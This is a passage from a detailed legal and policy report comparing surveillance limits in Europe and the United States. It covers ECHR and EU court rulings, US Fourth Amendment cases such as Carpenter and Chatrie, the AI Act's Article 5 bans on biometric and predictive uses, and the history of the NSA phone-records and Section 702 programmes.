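Two later cases against Russia come closer to outright prohibition. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist the authorities were prosecuting. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. He said the police had used face recognition to identify him and live cameras to locate him. A Russian court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his one-man demonstration.

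In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Russia neither confirmed nor denied using face recognition, and its law didn't require police to record such searches. The European Court of Human Rights inferred that police had used it because the government offered no other explanation for how they had identified Glukhin. The court required detailed rules and strong safeguards for face recognition, and the highest level of justification for live use. It doubted that Russian law was good enough, and also found that using such intrusive technology against Glukhin was not "necessary in a democratic society", because he had endangered nobody and his offence was minor.

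That part of the ruling would stand even if Russian police had obtained a warrant and kept a complete log, because they would still have had trouble justifying a facial recognition search for a man demonstrating peacefully with a cardboard figure. But the judges condemned the search because of what he had done, and they left open how they would treat a search for a violent demonstrator. They also did not decide whether police may scan a peaceful crowd for people wanted for serious crimes, which is closer to what London's police do.

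*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) concerned a law that required messaging services to store everyone's messages for up to six months and give the security services the means to decrypt them. The security services had ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram offers optional end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys. It replied that it couldn't decrypt the six suspects' chats without weakening the protection for everyone.

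The court accepted this. A weakness built into an app affects all its users, and a warrant can't confine it to one suspect the way it can limit a phone tap to one line. The judges found the duty to decrypt disproportionate on that ground, so they might decide differently about a method that opened only one suspect's phone. They also held that the law impaired "the very essence" of the right to private life, but only to the extent that it gave authorities general access to messages without sufficient safeguards. That qualification makes it hard to read even their strongest language as an outright ban.

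### The essence of a right in EU law

The European Court of Human Rights was referring to the "very essence" of a right by the 1980s, and the EU later included a similar idea in its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 52 of the Charter requires any limit on a right to respect the essence of that right and to be proportionate. In theory, judges first ask whether a law destroys the core of a right. If it does, they strike it down without weighing its possible benefits.

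The EU's Court of Justice used this reasoning in *Schrems* (2015), now known as *Schrems I*. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The court annulled the European Commission decision that allowed such transfers. It held that a law giving authorities access "on a generalised basis to the content of electronic communications" compromises the essence of the right to private life. It also held that a law violates the essence of the right to judicial protection if it gives people no way to go to court to see or correct their data.

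The rule about private life applies only to the content of communications. In 2014 the same court struck down an EU law that made phone and internet companies keep everyone's traffic and location data for between six months and two years. It found the law disproportionate, but said that the law left the essence of privacy intact because the companies didn't keep what people had said. The court has judged data retention by proportionality ever since, and governments have used that test to win exceptions.

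In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case brought by a French digital rights group and others, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that states may not order the retention of everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. But a state that faces a serious present or foreseeable threat to national security may order it for a limited and renewable period, subject to review by a court or independent body. To fight serious crime, states may order the retention of data on particular people, or from places such as airports and stations, according to the lawyer Simone Kuhlmann in Matulionyte and Zalnieriute's *Facial Recognition Technology across the Globe* (2024). An order covering a city's main station will still capture data on a large share of the city's residents.

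A second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in 2024, concerned a French agency that used IP addresses to ask internet providers for the names of people who shared pirated films and music. In 2020 the court had let states require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses only for national security, serious crime or serious threats to public security. In the new ruling it allowed this for any crime, provided that companies keep the addresses strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of someone's private life. The court generally didn't require a judge's approval to match an address to a name, but where repeated matches might reveal more about a person's private life, it required an independent review that is not wholly automated.

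| Data kept about everyone | To meet a serious threat to national security | To fight serious crime | To fight any crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and location data | Yes, for a limited period and with review | No | No |
| IP addresses of connections | Yes, for a limited period | Yes, for a limited period | Since 2024, if companies keep them strictly separate |
| Customers' names and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |

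Repeated renewals can also turn a limited retention period into a long one. France ordered a year's data retention on national security grounds in 2021 and issued a new order in each of the next three years.

### Does "essence" work as a ban?

The essence rule is formally an outright ban, but it has done little to stop surveillance. *Schrems I* is the only one of the court's major surveillance rulings to find a breach of the essence of privacy. Even there, the court annulled the Commission's decision on the narrower formal ground that the Commission had never properly established that American law protected Europeans' data.

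The judgment ended a legal arrangement for transferring data, but the American surveillance continued. The EU and the United States negotiated a replacement, which the Court of Justice annulled in 2020, mainly over proportionality and remedies. They then negotiated a third version. In September 2025 the EU's General Court, a lower court, rejected a challenge to that version by the French politician Philippe Latombe. It held that American agencies may collect data in bulk without prior independent approval as long as a court can review it afterwards. That is more lenient than *Big Brother Watch*, although Pinto de Albuquerque had called the Luxembourg court "the lighthouse for privacy rights in Europe." Latombe appealed the ruling.

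AI makes the rule's wording harder to apply because the court in *Schrems I* didn't decide whether reading by software counts as access to content "on a generalised basis". Suppose an agency has software read every email in a country and show officers one in a million. If the software's reading counts, the system is unlawful however good its safeguards. If access begins when an officer opens an email, judges would then assess whether the surveillance was proportionate, and the agency could offer safeguards such as logs and inspectors.

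The 2020 ruling concerned a French law that let the authorities make providers run automated analysis over all their users' traffic and location data to look for signs of terrorism. The court treated the analysis itself as a serious intrusion, whether or not a person later looked at the results. This gives some support to counting analysis by software as well as viewing by people. But the court allowed the practice during a serious threat to national security, if a court or independent body reviews the decision, the criteria are specific and reliable, and a person re-examines each match. The essence rule didn't apply because the data did not include the content of communications.

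The court has been similarly lenient about errors. Kuhlmann explains that it rejects a measure as unsuitable only if the measure is "manifestly inappropriate". It upheld automated checks on air passengers despite a fairly substantial number of false alerts, partly because staff verified the results. The case for European judges to forbid face recognition because it makes mistakes is therefore weak. The EU's outright bans on some uses of AI come from its legislators.

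### Reasonable searches in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", does not normally lead courts to ban surveillance outright. A court first decides whether the police carried out a search, which since *Katz v. United States* (1967) has included intruding on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The amendment imposes no limit if there was no search, but if there was one, the police usually needed a warrant. A magistrate may issue a warrant only for good grounds ("probable cause") and only if it describes what the police may search.

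American law was once stricter. From 1921 the Supreme Court held that even a warrant did not allow police to take someone's private papers merely as evidence, as opposed to stolen goods, contraband or the tools of a crime. The Court abandoned that rule in 1967. The law still bans general warrants, which let officers search widely without saying what they are looking for or where.

For decades, the Fourth Amendment did not protect much of the information people shared with companies. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records they had handed to their bank, and in 1979 it said the same about the phone numbers people dialled. This third-party doctrine treats anyone who shares information with a company as accepting the risk that the company will pass it on. If courts applied it without limit, most of what people do on a phone would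 be unprotected.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to obtain seven days of records showing which mobile phone masts a suspect's phone had used. Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained the records without one. The court reasoned that the records revealed far more than a list of phone numbers and that people can hardly avoid creating them, so customers hadn't shared them in any ordinary sense. It didn't decide whether police need a warrant for records covering shorter periods.

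In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) the Supreme Court had to decide about two hours. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000, and the police had no suspect. They got a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to report the phones that were near a place at a given time. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. The search had three steps:

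1. Google supplied data without names for the 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building during a particular hour.
2. For nine of them it supplied two hours of movements, including places outside the circle.
3. For three of them it supplied names and contact details, and one was Okello Chatrie.

Six of the nine justices held that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five, rejected the idea that police could collect a few hours of data without Fourth Amendment limits. Even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and officers can choose which hours they want from a database that covers everyone. She also rejected the argument that users had volunteered the data by switching the service on, because Google had repeatedly prompted them to do so and almost everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice. Justice Neil Gorsuch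 reached the same result by treating the data as Chatrie's property.

The court left it to the court of appeals to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held the second and third steps unlawful, because the warrant let officers choose whose data to examine without going back to a magistrate. The officers had first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The safeguard that worked was Google's own policy, which Google could have changed.

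In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals court in New Orleans held that geofence warrants are general warrants and so can never be valid, because their first step requires Google to search the records of hundreds of millions of people before it can identify anyone. Chatrie made the same argument, and the Supreme Court left it unresolved. If that reasoning prevailed, it could threaten many AI searches that start with everyone's data and work down to a suspect.

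Even so, a ruling like that may not help the defendant, because under the good-faith exception courts admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the police reasonably relied on it. The New Orleans court allowed the evidence, and so did the trial judge in Chatrie's case, who thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, predicted that the Supreme Court's decision would make no difference to Chatrie's conviction. He also called the technique obsolete, since Google moved Location History onto users' own devices in 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

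Alito's more lasting objection is that nobody can tell when the third-party doctrine still applies. He asked whether police need a warrant for someone's Google searches, which can be as revealing as their movements. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2025 that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected search records, according to Fallon, a lawyer who compared the two rulings. *Chatrie* doesn't settle whether police need a warrant for searches, or whether agencies may buy location data they would need a warrant to demand.

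It also doesn't settle what happens when cameras collect the data. The Supreme Court has long held that drivers on public roads can't expect their journeys to be private, which helps police who scan faces in the street. But an archive of faces would reveal people's past movements much as Location History did. A federal appeals court relied on *Carpenter* in 2021 when it ruled against Baltimore's use of aircraft to film most of the city by day without a warrant. If the Supreme Court extended that reasoning to face recognition, police would probably need a warrant to search the archive but could keep the cameras.

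## What surveillance does EU law ban, and what do its exceptions allow?

European judges mostly tell governments to improve surveillance systems, but EU legislators have banned some kinds of surveillance. The bans are in Article 5 of the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in the member states, and they took effect in February 2025. One prohibits most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and five others also concern watching people.

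### Five bans and where they stop

| Practice that Article 5 forbids | What stays legal | Kind of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people on their behaviour or character, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Scores that have fair consequences in the context they came from | Outright for unrelated contexts, otherwise a proportionality test |
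| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Software that supports a person's assessment of facts linked to a crime | Outright but narrow |
| Building or expanding face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Collecting pictures of particular people | Outright |
| Using people's biometric data to infer their race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling and filtering lawfully acquired data, and some sorting by police | Conditional |
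| Real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places | Searches for three listed purposes | Conditional |

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) is the main guide where the bans' limits are disputed. The current version was released on 29 July 2025 and doesn't bind the courts, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

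The Commission first wanted to ban social scoring only by public authorities, according to a 2021 presentation in the Council of the EU's files. The final text also covers companies. In one of the guidelines' examples, a life insurer breaks the law by using software that analyses customers' spending from bank data to help set premiums, because that data has nothing to do with whether they qualify for insurance.

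The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions about people that are based solely on profiling or their personal traits. The guidelines give the example of a tax authority whose software picks out likely criminals by traits such as dual nationality, place of birth and number of children. That is illegal, but the authority could lawfully use software to help an inspector who already has evidence of a false return. Software that predicts burglaries street by street is generally outside the ban because it assesses places, not people. Residents of a street it marks as dangerous may still be affected much as if it had assessed them individually.

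The scraping ban is aimed at companies like Clearview AI, which has collected billions of faces from the internet, and it has no exception for the police. It doesn't cover scraping faces to train an image generator, because the generator isn't used to recognise people. Germany may soon test the ban's limits. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, has proposed letting police search publicly accessible pictures online for a face, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*. Police probably couldn't do that quickly unless somebody had collected and indexed the faces first.

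Ireland is having a similar argument about categorisation, over a bill that would let police perform "biometric analysis" on recordings. Critics say this would include sorting people into categories. Alice-Mary Higgins, an independent senator, objected that the new term sidesteps EU safeguards on identification. According to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*, the justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, replied that biometric analysis only filters material and, unlike identification, doesn't check anyone against a database. The wording of Article 5 helps the minister, because its exception mentions "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which could exempt the police from the ban if read broadly. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* describes a narrower exception for data sets that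 the police or others acquired lawfully.

The other four rules also ban selling a system for the prohibited purpose, while the real-time rule bans only its use. A company may therefore sell live face recognition to a police force that has no legal power to use it.

### One request under the real-time rule

Suppose detectives are looking for a man suspected of murder, and an informant tells them that he will pass through the capital's main railway station at the weekend. They want the station's cameras to compare every face with his photograph. Article 5 allows this only if it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

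- to find missing people or specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to locate or identify someone suspected of a listed offence that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

The Act's Annex II lists 16 offences, including murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime, but not burglary. Legislators selected them from the 32 in the law on European arrest warrants, and the Act's preamble explains the four-year sentence threshold as a test of seriousness. According to Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, the rules will probably apply differently between countries because each defines the offences in its own way. The same conduct might justify a live search in one country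 but not in another.

Even for a permitted purpose, police can use live identification only if their country has passed a law allowing it. Each country may allow it for all of the permitted purposes, some of them or none. The government must send any such law to the Commission within 30 days of its adoption.

The police force must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. The detectives then apply to a judge or an independent authority whose decisions are binding, with objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate. The judge weighs the harm that might follow if the cameras stay off against the consequences for everyone who walks through the station, and limits any approved search to a certain time, place and set of people. For example, a judge might allow a search at two entrances on Saturday but refuse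 one across the whole network for a month.

If the informant calls an hour before the train arrives, the detectives may start the search at once and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. They may also register the system afterwards, but they must still complete the impact assessment beforehand. If the judge refuses authorisation, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. They may already have arrested the suspect by then. Article 5 doesn't specify what happens to him in that case, so it depends on national law.

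The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting. That would make it hard to use watchlists like the Metropolitan Police's, which have 17,000 names or more. The police also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the software's output, so an officer has to check the match before making an arrest. After using the system, the force notifies the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which oversees AI products. Those authorities send yearly reports to the Commission, which publishes totals.

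Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, found a gap in this demanding procedure. Developers can test systems in real conditions in a "sandbox" supervised by a regulator, without the impact assessment or the registration. According to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, he fears that police could then use such a system in an emergency.

### The same search with one fact changed

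The ban doesn't apply if the detectives arrive on Monday and search the weekend's recordings instead. It covers only systems that make the match "without a significant delay", which the Act doesn't define. The European Commission would decide case by case, but generally considers a delay significant once the person has probably left the place. Police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes because, according to the Act's preamble, minor delays shouldn't be used to get around it.

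Searching recordings is high-risk under the Act, which means it is legal but subject to extra duties. When police search recordings for a particular suspect or convict, they will have to get authorisation in advance or request it within 48 hours. They won't need it when they first identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. The list of 16 offences doesn't apply, so police may also search for suspects in other crimes, such as burglary. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

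Those duties aren't in force yet. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* expected them around mid-2026 and argued that states couldn't use the technology until they had updated their laws. The EU has since postponed high-risk rules of this kind to December 2027. Until then, the main limit is data protection law, which lets police process biometric data only if it is "strictly necessary". According to the reading in EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France’s police profiling*, the court's interpretation of that phrase means police may never take suspects' fingerprints and photographs as a matter of routine.

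Many police forces began matching faces in recorded material long before the Act. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, lists 16 member states whose police do this. Austria's police had used their software 581 times and identified 83 suspects, about one for every seven searches. In TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest*, EDRi's Chloé Berthélémy calls the difference between live and later searches "largely a procedural distinction" and says a delay doesn't reduce the threat. Her argument is strong for protests, because police can search years-old footage to find out whether someone who is now an opposition politician once attended a demonstration, a danger Tracol also describes. However, only a live search can send officers after someone who is still in the crowd.

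Suppose that a shop in the station scans its customers for known shoplifters. The real-time rule covers law enforcement, so it doesn't apply to a shop acting for itself. But the EU's general data protection law does apply, and it forbids most processing of biometric data to identify people. Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 for scanning shoppers to find people whom courts had barred from its stores. If the detectives asked the shop to look for their suspect, the real-time rule would apply.

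The ban also doesn't apply at passport control, because the Act doesn't count border control areas as publicly accessible. Identifying travellers there is another high-risk use. An airport contains both kinds of space, so cameras in the departures hall and at the passport desk can fall under different rules. A cross-party group of MEPs raised a similar question in 2024, when they asked the Commission how the ban treats cameras outside a school that film both the street and people going in (European Parliament, 2024).

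An intelligence service looking for the same man because it suspects he is a spy needs none of these permissions under the Act, which doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security. The service still has to obey its own country's law and the European Convention on Human Rights, including the safeguards in *Big Brother Watch* if it intercepts communications in bulk. The exemption doesn't cover using the system to help detectives with the murder, but an outsider would have trouble finding out about that use.

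### How Parliament's total ban became a list of exceptions

The Commission's 2021 proposal already allowed live identification in cases involving missing people, terrorist threats and serious crime. The Council presentation described three other bans as absolute: those on subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups and social scoring. It described the whole list of bans as "deliberately narrow".

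In June 2023 Parliament voted for much broader bans. Its text banned anyone from using live identification in public places, without exceptions, and allowed searches of recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval. It also banned emotion recognition by police and border guards, and predictive policing, whether it was based on places or profiles.

National governments wanted more freedom for their police, including to use predictive policing. During the negotiations, MEPs considered accepting some live identification in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. In the final deal of December 2023, Parliament lost the total ban on live identification but kept bans on scraping, on sensitive categorisation and on some crime prediction, none of which the Commission had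 proposed. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) finds more prohibitions in the final Act than in the original proposal, while Tracol, looking only at face recognition, sees a partial ban with "many broad exceptions". Both are right, but anyone who thinks police cameras matter more than the other practices will consider this a poor trade.

Parliament also gave up its demand to ban police use of emotion recognition. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists emotion recognition as high-risk wherever Article 5 doesn't ban it. Once the postponed duties apply, police will need documentation, logs and human oversight for software that purportedly detects a suspect's fear, and national law must permit its use. They won't have to tell the suspect they are using it if the law allows the software for investigating crime.

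The Act's reasoning does little to explain why it restricts police use of emotion-recognition software less than employers' use. According to its preamble, software may not read emotions reliably, because people express them differently across cultures and situations. The preamble justifies the ban at work and in schools by the imbalance of power there. But a suspect in an interview room has less power than most employees, and software that misreads a nervous job applicant will also misread a nervous witness. Bargaining between Parliament and governments more likely explains the difference. Bouchagiar's proposal to ban police from using such software altogether would restore much of what Parliament had voted for.

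### Which countries have allowed live identification

Sweden has used almost all the exceptions that the Act allows. Its parliament passed a law, due to take effect on 1 July 2026, that lets police use live facial recognition to find kidnapping and trafficking victims, respond to threats to life, and locate suspects in serious crimes and convicts who have yet to serve their sentences. Police need a court's permission, but in urgent cases, such as when a suspect may leave the country, they can start first and apply within 24 hours. Parliament acted in response to gang violence. Shootings had killed 23 bystanders in three years, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*.

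Italy chose a narrower law after a political dispute that Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) covered in July. According to Biometric Update's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, the decree took effect in late September 2026 and limits live facial recognition in public places to preventing specific threats and finding missing people. Police must create a separate database for each event and delete it when the legal time limit expires. They may also search recordings to fight crime.

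Germany's Bundestag voted in July 2026 to let the federal police use live face recognition when there is an urgent danger to the state or to a person. But too few members may have been present for a valid majority, so the result needed confirmation before the Bundesrat could consider it.

The EU's bans on live identification (such as face recognition), biometric categorisation and crime prediction don't bind every police force in the EU. As applied to police, these bans rest on the EU's data protection powers, and treaty opt-outs largely exempt Denmark, and partly exempt Ireland, from rules made for police under those powers.

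States may also be stricter than the Act. According to EDRi's guide, any of them could close all the exceptions and extend the ban to private companies. The three laws above do the opposite, since without them police could not lawfully have run any live searches. The Act's exceptions gave governments a template, and campaigners who feared function creep can fairly cite this as an example. In September 2026 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights warned of "how quickly measures framed as exceptional can start to feel routine".

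The agency studied seven countries and found unclear laws, uneven safeguards and little openness about which techniques police use. It also questioned about 1,000 people at events and in public places. *La UE alerta de la poca transparencia y regulación en la identificación* (Sánchez Solís, 2026) reports that 29% thought knowing about such identification might persuade them to stay away from a demonstration, and 37% feared that someone would use the data for unauthorised purposes. People don't always do what they tell a survey, so the 29% figure is better evidence of worry than of how many people would stay away.

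### Face recognition at Budapest Pride

Much can depend on when face recognition software makes a match, as a case in Hungary shows. In March 2025, the Hungarian parliament passed a law that let police ban marches such as Budapest Pride and use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Police banned the march, but huge crowds joined it on 28 June. TechRadar lists the event as an example of live scanning and reports that the authorities monitored marchers biometrically. The police later said they would not penalise participants.

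If officers identified marchers live, they would have no defence under Article 5, because joining a banned march is not one of the 16 offences, doesn't carry four years in prison and threatens nobody's life. Hungary's best argument would be that its system compares still pictures with official photographs afterwards, which the ban doesn't cover. That argument gets weaker the faster the system works. A march lasts for hours, so someone matched within minutes would still be there, and under the Commission's test that would probably count as real time.

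The ban would not cover a search the following week, and the Act's rules on recordings weren't in force. According to Tracol, Hungary's police face databases hold 30 million photographs, about three for every inhabitant. The marchers probably have stronger protection against a later search under *Glukhin*, in which the European Court of Human Rights condemned the use of face recognition against a peaceful demonstrator. No ruling under Article 5 on Hungary's practice had come to light by December 2026.

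### Fines and the enforcement record

A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is the higher one once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

Police forces might not face fines, because each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. The real-time rule applies almost entirely to police, so a country could choose not to fine violations of it at all. EU bodies, such as the border agency Frontex, can be fined at most €1.5 million.

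National authorities have been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2025. A year after the bans took effect, none had announced any enforcement action, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and no enforcement decision under Article 5 was publicly known by December 2026. Companies may have dropped banned products before authorities had to act, which would be a success for the law. But enforcement is split among many authorities, and in September 2026 some countries still hadn't set up the supervisors they needed. When police also keep their methods secret, the lack of known enforcement doesn't show whether they are obeying the ban.

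The list of bans can still grow. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that since 2 December 2026 the list has included AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

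## What happened where powers were banned and where they were regulated?

The EU's bans are too new to have much of a record, but the United States has been banning and regulating surveillance for more than twenty years. The best comparison is between two National Security Agency (NSA) programmes that Edward Snowden exposed in the same week of June 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records but kept the other programme, known as Section 702, under safeguards that it later tightened.

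### The phone records programme

Under the first programme, phone companies each day sent the NSA records of a large share of Americans' calls. The records listed which number had called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. An analyst who linked a number to terrorism could look up every number it had called or received a call from, then those numbers' contacts, and until 2014 the contacts of those contacts too.

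The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material, reviewed the programme in January 2014. It could not find one terrorism investigation in which the records had concretely changed the outcome. In seven years the records had arguably led investigators to one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. A majority recommended closing the programme.

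The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 banned the bulk collection of phone records but let the NSA keep a narrower power. Phone companies held the records, and with a court order the agency could obtain those of a suspect's number and of numbers up to two contacts away. With 40 targets in 2017, the NSA still received about 534 million records, including duplicates. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected under the new system because companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020. The oversight board calculated that the system had cost $100 million and had twice given the FBI information it didn't already have.

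Nobody has publicly shown that ending bulk collection let an attack through. But Congress banned the programme whose defenders had the weakest evidence that it worked, so the result is a poor guide to what would happen if a legislature banned a power that did work.

### Why Congress kept Section 702

Section 702, added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, let agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly meets in secret, approved the procedures a year at a time but did not approve individual targets. When a target wrote to an American, the agencies stored that exchange too. FBI staff could search the stored communications for that American by name, phone number or email address without a warrant.

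The oversight board judged this programme much more favourably. In 2014 it found about 30 cases in which Section 702 had first led the government to unknown terrorists or plots. The House Intelligence Committee's *FISA Reauthorization* (2023), a report by the committee's Republican majority, ranks it among the intelligence agencies' most effective tools. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). That figure shows how often analysts use the material, but not how much they could have learned some other way.

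Evidence that the collection is valuable doesn't show that searching it for Americans is valuable too. In 2023 the board supported renewing the programme but complained that it had received little justification for the nearly five million searches for Americans that the FBI ran from 2019 to 2022. Three of its five members wanted the court to approve such searches before anyone read the results.

### Counting the FBI's searches

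Until 2021 the FBI's software included Section 702 data in searches by default, so employees could search foreign intelligence without meaning to. In an April 2022 opinion, the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper searches, according to Locke Step in the opinion newsletter *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. FBI staff had looked up people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

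The official counts then fell steeply. Each year in the table runs from December to November.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans' data | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million, including repeats | The FBI began excluding Section 702 data by default |
| 2022 | 119,383 | The FBI stopped counting repeats |
| 2023 | 57,094 | The FBI introduced penalties for careless searches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Congress wrote stricter rules into law |
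| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI gave no public reason for the rise |

Some of the first drop came from the new way of counting. Under the old method, the 2022 figure would have been about 204,000. The 2021 figure, reported in Nextgov's *FBI Ran Over 3 Million Searches on Americans' Electronic Data* (2022), was also unusually high. Nearly 1.9 million of that year's search terms related to potential victims, according to JURIST's *FBI reports 3.4M warrantless US data searches in 2021* (2022). The figures can also overstate the number of Americans involved. If an employee runs 50 searches together and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50.

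The later drop is better evidence that safeguards can work. The 2024 law requires FBI staff to write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American. The Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The law also bans most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) attributes the low numbers to tighter controls and "individual caution" among staff. Some of that caution may have stopped legitimate searches, but the totals can't show whether it did.

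The totals may also be incomplete. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the approvals and records the law requires, according to press reports collected in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. With these filters, an analyst could run a broad search, then narrow the results to one American's messages. The court reportedly treated the narrowing as a search of that person and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters.

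Staff hadn't logged these as searches for Americans, so auditors had no reason to review them and the searches could be missing from the yearly count, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* Before the ruling, Goitein (2026) had told Congress that the real number might be much higher because the FBI hadn't tracked all its searches.

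Eight days after the ruling, the government published *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet that puts the FBI's compliance rate at 98.9% and says auditors review every search for an American. At that rate, about 80 of the 7,413 searches in 2025 broke the rules, down from 278,000. But the rate could be accurate for the logged searches and leave out every filtered one. The government hadn't published the opinion by late October 2026, so outsiders don't know how many filtered searches there were.

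The 2024 law restricted the FBI but also widened the programme. It added international drug trafficking to the purposes for which agencies may collect intelligence, and required more types of companies to help them. ODNI estimates that the number of foreign targets rose 30%, from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. Over the same two years, the number of search terms that the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used to look for information about Americans roughly doubled, from 3,755 to 7,724.

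### A lapse that stopped nothing

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that legislators would have to reconsider it. The main dispute has been whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for an American's communications. A proposal to require one failed in the House of Representatives in April 2024 on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

Opponents of a warrant rule argue that the government already holds the messages lawfully. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares searching them to FBI agents consulting a suspect's tax returns, which they can get from the tax authority without a warrant. It adds that the surveillance court has held four times that a search of the database is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. But the tax authority got the returns from the taxpayer, whereas the NSA collected the American's messages by targeting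 someone else. A federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that each search does need its own constitutional justification. A Brooklyn judge later found that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant, though she let prosecutors keep the evidence.

On 29 April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the FISA surveillance program for three years. The bill required a lawyer's approval for each search and set prison terms of up to five years for deliberate misuse, but did not require a warrant. It also banned a digital dollar, a ban the Senate wouldn't accept. Congress settled for a 45-day extension, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend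 FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Six days later the House rejected another short extension by 198 to 218. Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, a housing regulator whom President Trump had made acting intelligence director. Another 19 Republicans voted no because the bill had no warrant requirement, according to Locke Step.

Section 702 expired on 12 June, but collection continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) reports that existing court orders remain valid until their own expiry dates, the latest of which is 17 March 2027. Jay Clayton, the new intelligence director, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies stopped cooperating.

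If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two Republican committee chairs have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the powers before the new Congress arrived, while the Democratic senator Ron Wyden wanted major reforms first, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

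### Total Information Awareness

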